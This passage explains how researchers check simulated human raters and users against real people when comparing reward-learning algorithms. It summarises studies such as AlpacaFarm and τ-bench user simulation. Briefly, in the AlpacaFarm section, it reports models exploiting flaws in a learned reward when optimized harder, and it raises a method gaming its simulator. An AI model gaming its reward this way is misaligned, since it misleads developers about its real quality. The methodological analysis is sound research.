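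The most important comparison between real and simulated answers is the error rate at each reward gap. In the one-hour plan for the drink robot, 20 participants would give 240 answers at a gap of 5. Simulated customers with β = 1 and no slips would make about 2 errors on these, and customers with a 5% slip rate would make about 13. If the real participants made 13 errors and the simulator makes 2, the simulator is missing a source of error. Errors spread across most participants suggest adding a flat error rate, while errors concentrated in a few people suggest that β varies more than the simulator allows.

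Lowering everyone's β would be the wrong fix, because the value needed to produce 13 errors at a gap of 5 (β = 0.56) would also raise the error rate at a gap of 1 from 27% to 36%.

Simulated tie rates often fail to match participants' because programs like B-Pref use a sharp threshold. If participants call a tie on 60% of the pairs with a gap of 0.2, no single threshold can match them, but drawing a new threshold for each question can. Comparing ties on early and late videos with the same gap is also worthwhile, because B-Pref's threshold rises as the robot improves and people's may not.

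To measure consistency, the plan repeats 16 pairs per person, or 320 in all. If every customer had β = 1 and made only random errors, the simulator would produce about 97 contradictions, and nearly always between 81 and 112. If the participants made as many errors as the simulated customers but contradicted themselves only 50 times, then some of their errors were systematic. The simulator could give each customer a misjudgment of each pair that stays the same when the pair is repeated, plus a smaller random error. If the researchers can see the cause of the systematic errors, such as people overlooking an early spill, they should model that cause instead.

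The last comparison is between the first and second halves of the session. With about 860 scored answers in each half, a difference of less than 4 percentage points could be chance. If the error rate rises by more than that, researchers can lower β as the number of questions grows. How β should fall after question 100 is unknown, because no participant answered more than 100 questions. If each customer in the large experiment answers 1,000 questions, researchers can try both a β that keeps falling and one that levels off.

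After repairing the simulator, the researchers should test it on fresh answers, because held-out answers that are reused over a few rounds of adjustment in effect become part of the fitting. If no simple repair works, they can find out whether the missing behavior matters by running a small version of the experiment with and without a rough imitation of it. If the same algorithm performs best both times, they can leave the simulator as it is and report the failed check. Otherwise, they shouldn't rank the algorithms until they have measured that behavior properly.

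Passing all four comparisons means little in a very small pilot. Three people would give only 36 answers at a gap of 5, and if the true slip rate were 5%, there would be a 13% chance that all of them were correct.

### A decision rule for two algorithms

The rule is to accept a ranking only if it holds across the range that the pilot leaves open. In practice:

1. Before the run, write down the range for each setting and the smallest difference in score that would matter, say 1 point.
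2. Run both algorithms at several values across the range, with the same simulated customers for each, and with enough runs that luck contributes much less than 1 point.
3. If one algorithm leads by at least 1 point everywhere, accept the ranking.
4. If the difference stays below 1 point everywhere, call it a draw and choose on other grounds, such as how annoying the questions are.
5. If the lead changes hands, find the value where it does, and collect more human data to learn which side of it people are on.

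A result in between, such as a lead that shrinks below 1 point at one end of the range, supports only the weaker claim that the algorithm is not noticeably worse.

For the two drink-robot algorithms, the pilot's range runs from 0.93, where ask-three-times leads by 2.9 points, to 1.85, where ask-once leads by 7.5. The lead changes at about 1.16. An experimenter who used only the pilot's average would have declared ask-once the winner, which the pilot doesn't justify. If the range had been 1.3 to 1.5, ask-once would have led by more than a point throughout, and the pilot would have supported ranking it first.

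To choose between the algorithms, the researchers need a range that excludes 1.16, which requires more people rather than more answers from the same 20. If the estimate stays at 1.39 and each person answers 20 questions, the pilot needs roughly 75 people in total. The new participants should answer questions like those the algorithms will ask, which here means a gap of 1. The researchers should also fix the number of participants in advance. If they check the range after every new person and stop as soon as it excludes 1.16, they will pick the wrong algorithm too often.

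This calculation still gives every customer the same β. If β varies between customers, one method overtakes another at a different average β, so the researchers should look for that point by simulating customers with varied β.

Choosing each uncertain setting separately can easily produce simulated customers that the pilot data rule out. For example, combining the lowest plausible β with the highest plausible slip rate, say 0.93 and 11%, counts some of the errors twice and produces customers who are wrong 33% of the time at a gap of 1. To avoid this, the software resamples the pilot. It picks 20 participants at random, allowing repeats, refits all the settings together, and does this many times. Each refit gives one combination of settings that the data support.

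### Simulators trained on large sets of human labels

Language model researchers can sometimes skip the pilot because they already have thousands of human judgments. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* used such judgments to build its simulated rater, a reward model based on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula without a separate β, so the scale of the rewards sets the noise. If people in the training data often disagreed about replies like the two being compared, the two get similar rewards and the simulated answer is nearly random. The noise therefore comes from data and can differ between pairs. But the model can't distinguish two people who firmly disagree from one person who wavers. It simulates a single average rater, with the weakness that the majority of five exposed.

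The Google DeepMind team trained a nine-billion-parameter model on choices made by a much larger simulator. They hoped that the simulated choices would be too complex for the learner to represent fully, as human choices may be. Their best algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 simulated choices to match what an ordinary method achieved with 200,000, and they project a thousandfold reduction at a million choices. The simulator that gave the feedback also judged the results on 1,000 new prompts, and the paper reports no final test with people. The tenfold reduction has therefore been shown only for that simulator. It may well hold for people, but a method that learned to exploit the simulator's quirks would also have scored well.

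An older project, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), simulated the workers who compare a language model's replies. It made 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts to imitate differences between people, then reversed 25% of the answers at random to imitate one person's inconsistency. It did go back to people, collecting human answers on 10,000 pairs and retraining several of the methods on them.

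The noise turned out to matter more than the accuracy. A single GPT-4 annotator agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth person did (66%). By that measure it was an excellent stand-in. But it was far too consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others from the same source:

| Source of the answers | Difference from the majority |
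|---|---|
| People | 35% |
| 13 simulated annotators, no reversed answers | 26% |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% reversed | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 annotator | 10% |

With human feedback, models improved at first as they were optimized harder for the learned reward, then got worse because they had begun to exploit its flaws. The noisy simulated annotators reproduced this decline, but the single GPT-4 annotator didn't. In the GPT-4 simulation, best-of-1024, which generates 1,024 replies and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, looked much better than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With human feedback and human judges, however, PPO won 55% of comparisons against a reference model and best-of-1024 won 51%.

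The table also suggests that reversing 25% of the answers was too much. By a rough calculation that treats all pairs as equally hard, reversing about 12% would have matched the human figure. The extra noise did no obvious harm. For ten systems with both simulated and human scores, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Four of the ten were existing models, such as GPT-4, that the team only evaluated, and some of these were easy to rank. Among the other six, the correlation was 0.94, with one neighboring pair swapped.

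A realistic simulator is a poor source of training data, though. When people judged the results, PPO trained on the noisy simulated answers won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the 44% won by the model it started from. PPO trained on the consistent GPT-4 annotator won 50%. Someone who wants a good model should therefore train on the least noisy answers available. The noise is useful only for finding out which method will work once real people supply the answers.

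### Language models that play the user

A language model can also play a customer throughout a conversation, explaining a problem, answering questions and complaining. This kind of simulated user has no β to adjust, and it is harder to list in advance how it will differ from a human. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that researchers had rarely compared simulated and human users directly.

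*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of simulated users with real people. In the study, 451 people played customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test for customer-service programs, and were compared with 31 language models in the same role. The paper measures how closely users resemble people by averaging six scores: four for how the user talks and reacts, one for how often the program succeeds, and one for how the user rates it. Groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with each other, while the best simulated user scored 76.0.

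The simulated users were too easy to serve. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and wrote short messages 1% of the time, compared with 29%. The models tended to give all the necessary information at once and seldom got angry. The customer-service program solved 64% of the tasks with people and up to 78% with simulated users. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike, so using a newer one may not solve the problem. Four models that other teams had trained to imitate users or human behavior scored only 47 to 67.

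These results show that simulated users inflate scores, but not whether they also rank programs wrongly. The human study couldn't test that because everyone talked to the same program.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to repair one simulated user by describing in its instructions how it differed from people. Some features moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the program's success rates matched the human ones less well. The experiment was small, with 50 tasks, but it is a good reason to repeat every check after a repair, including those the simulator had already passed.

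Their advice also applies to noise pilots. They recommend using different people's data to improve the simulator and to evaluate it, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies the related problem of how the choice of simulated user for training affects an assistant's ability to work with real people.

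### Final tests with people

Many reward-learning algorithms never get a final test with outside users. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their algorithm with anyone other than the authors, and only 41% of those that did included non-experts.

Their own method, SDP, starts training the reward estimate before the teacher answers anything, using 50,000 steps of random, mostly useless behavior, each labeled with the lowest possible reward. They added SDP to four algorithms on nine tasks, with simulated teachers that answered from the true reward. It helped significantly in 23 of the 36 combinations and never did significant harm.

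Sixteen people then taught two simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum with 40 comparisons and swinging up a pole on a cart with 48. Each person taught both PEBBLE and PEBBLE with SDP. The version with SDP did significantly better on both tasks, in either its final score or its progress throughout training. On the cart task, SDP performed about as well with people as with the simulated teacher.

Muslimani and Taylor chose these tasks because they need few answers, so the result is weak evidence about harder ones. Twelve of the sixteen participants had a background in AI or machine learning. The study found no significant differences by age, gender or education, but with groups this small it could have detected only very large ones.

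The other final test concerns R4, a method introduced in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that learns from ratings of single clips. The simulated ratings had no errors, because the program sorted clips into classes by their true reward. Eight people then rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged hopping robot, or both, with as many rating classes as they liked. They used between 4 and 12 classes and often put clips with nearly the same true reward in different classes, which the simulated rater would rarely do.

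R4 still outperformed RbRL, an earlier method for learning from ratings. With people's ratings, R4 averaged −28 on the reaching task, against −45 for RbRL, and 1,410 on the hopping task, against 724. R4's results with simulated ratings were only slightly better. One possible reason, from an analysis in the paper's appendix, is that R4 can still learn the right order from noisy ratings as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. Scattered errors therefore tend to cancel, and only a consistent bias would reverse the order.

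The number of classes may have contributed too. In the paper's simulations, changing that number made RbRL worse but not R4. A pilot would have shown that people's scales vary this much, and the simulated raters' scales could then have varied too. The final test also made rating fairly easy. Participants rated a fixed set of old clips, had guidance on what good behavior looks like, and could skip any clip they were unsure about. Seven of the eight participants worked or studied in computing.

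Both final tests confirmed a ranking from simulations that used no measured noise, which is a fair point against pilots. When one algorithm leads by a lot, the exact error rate may not matter, and the decision rule would have accepted the ranking at almost any β. However, a method that wins in simulation and then fails with people is less likely to be published, so successes like these are probably overrepresented. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) took an intermediate approach by testing its method against scoring errors in simulation before comparing real users with a scripted teacher.

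None of these studies runs a small pilot, fits a simulator to it, and then does a final test with new people. *AlpacaFarm* comes closest, since it used human answers to shape and check its simulator and then retrained the methods on human feedback. But it relied on 10,000 human comparisons, and the people who judged the final models came from the same pool of workers who supplied those comparisons. A complete example may exist, perhaps in research on dialogue systems, where simulated users were already common enough for a survey in 2006.
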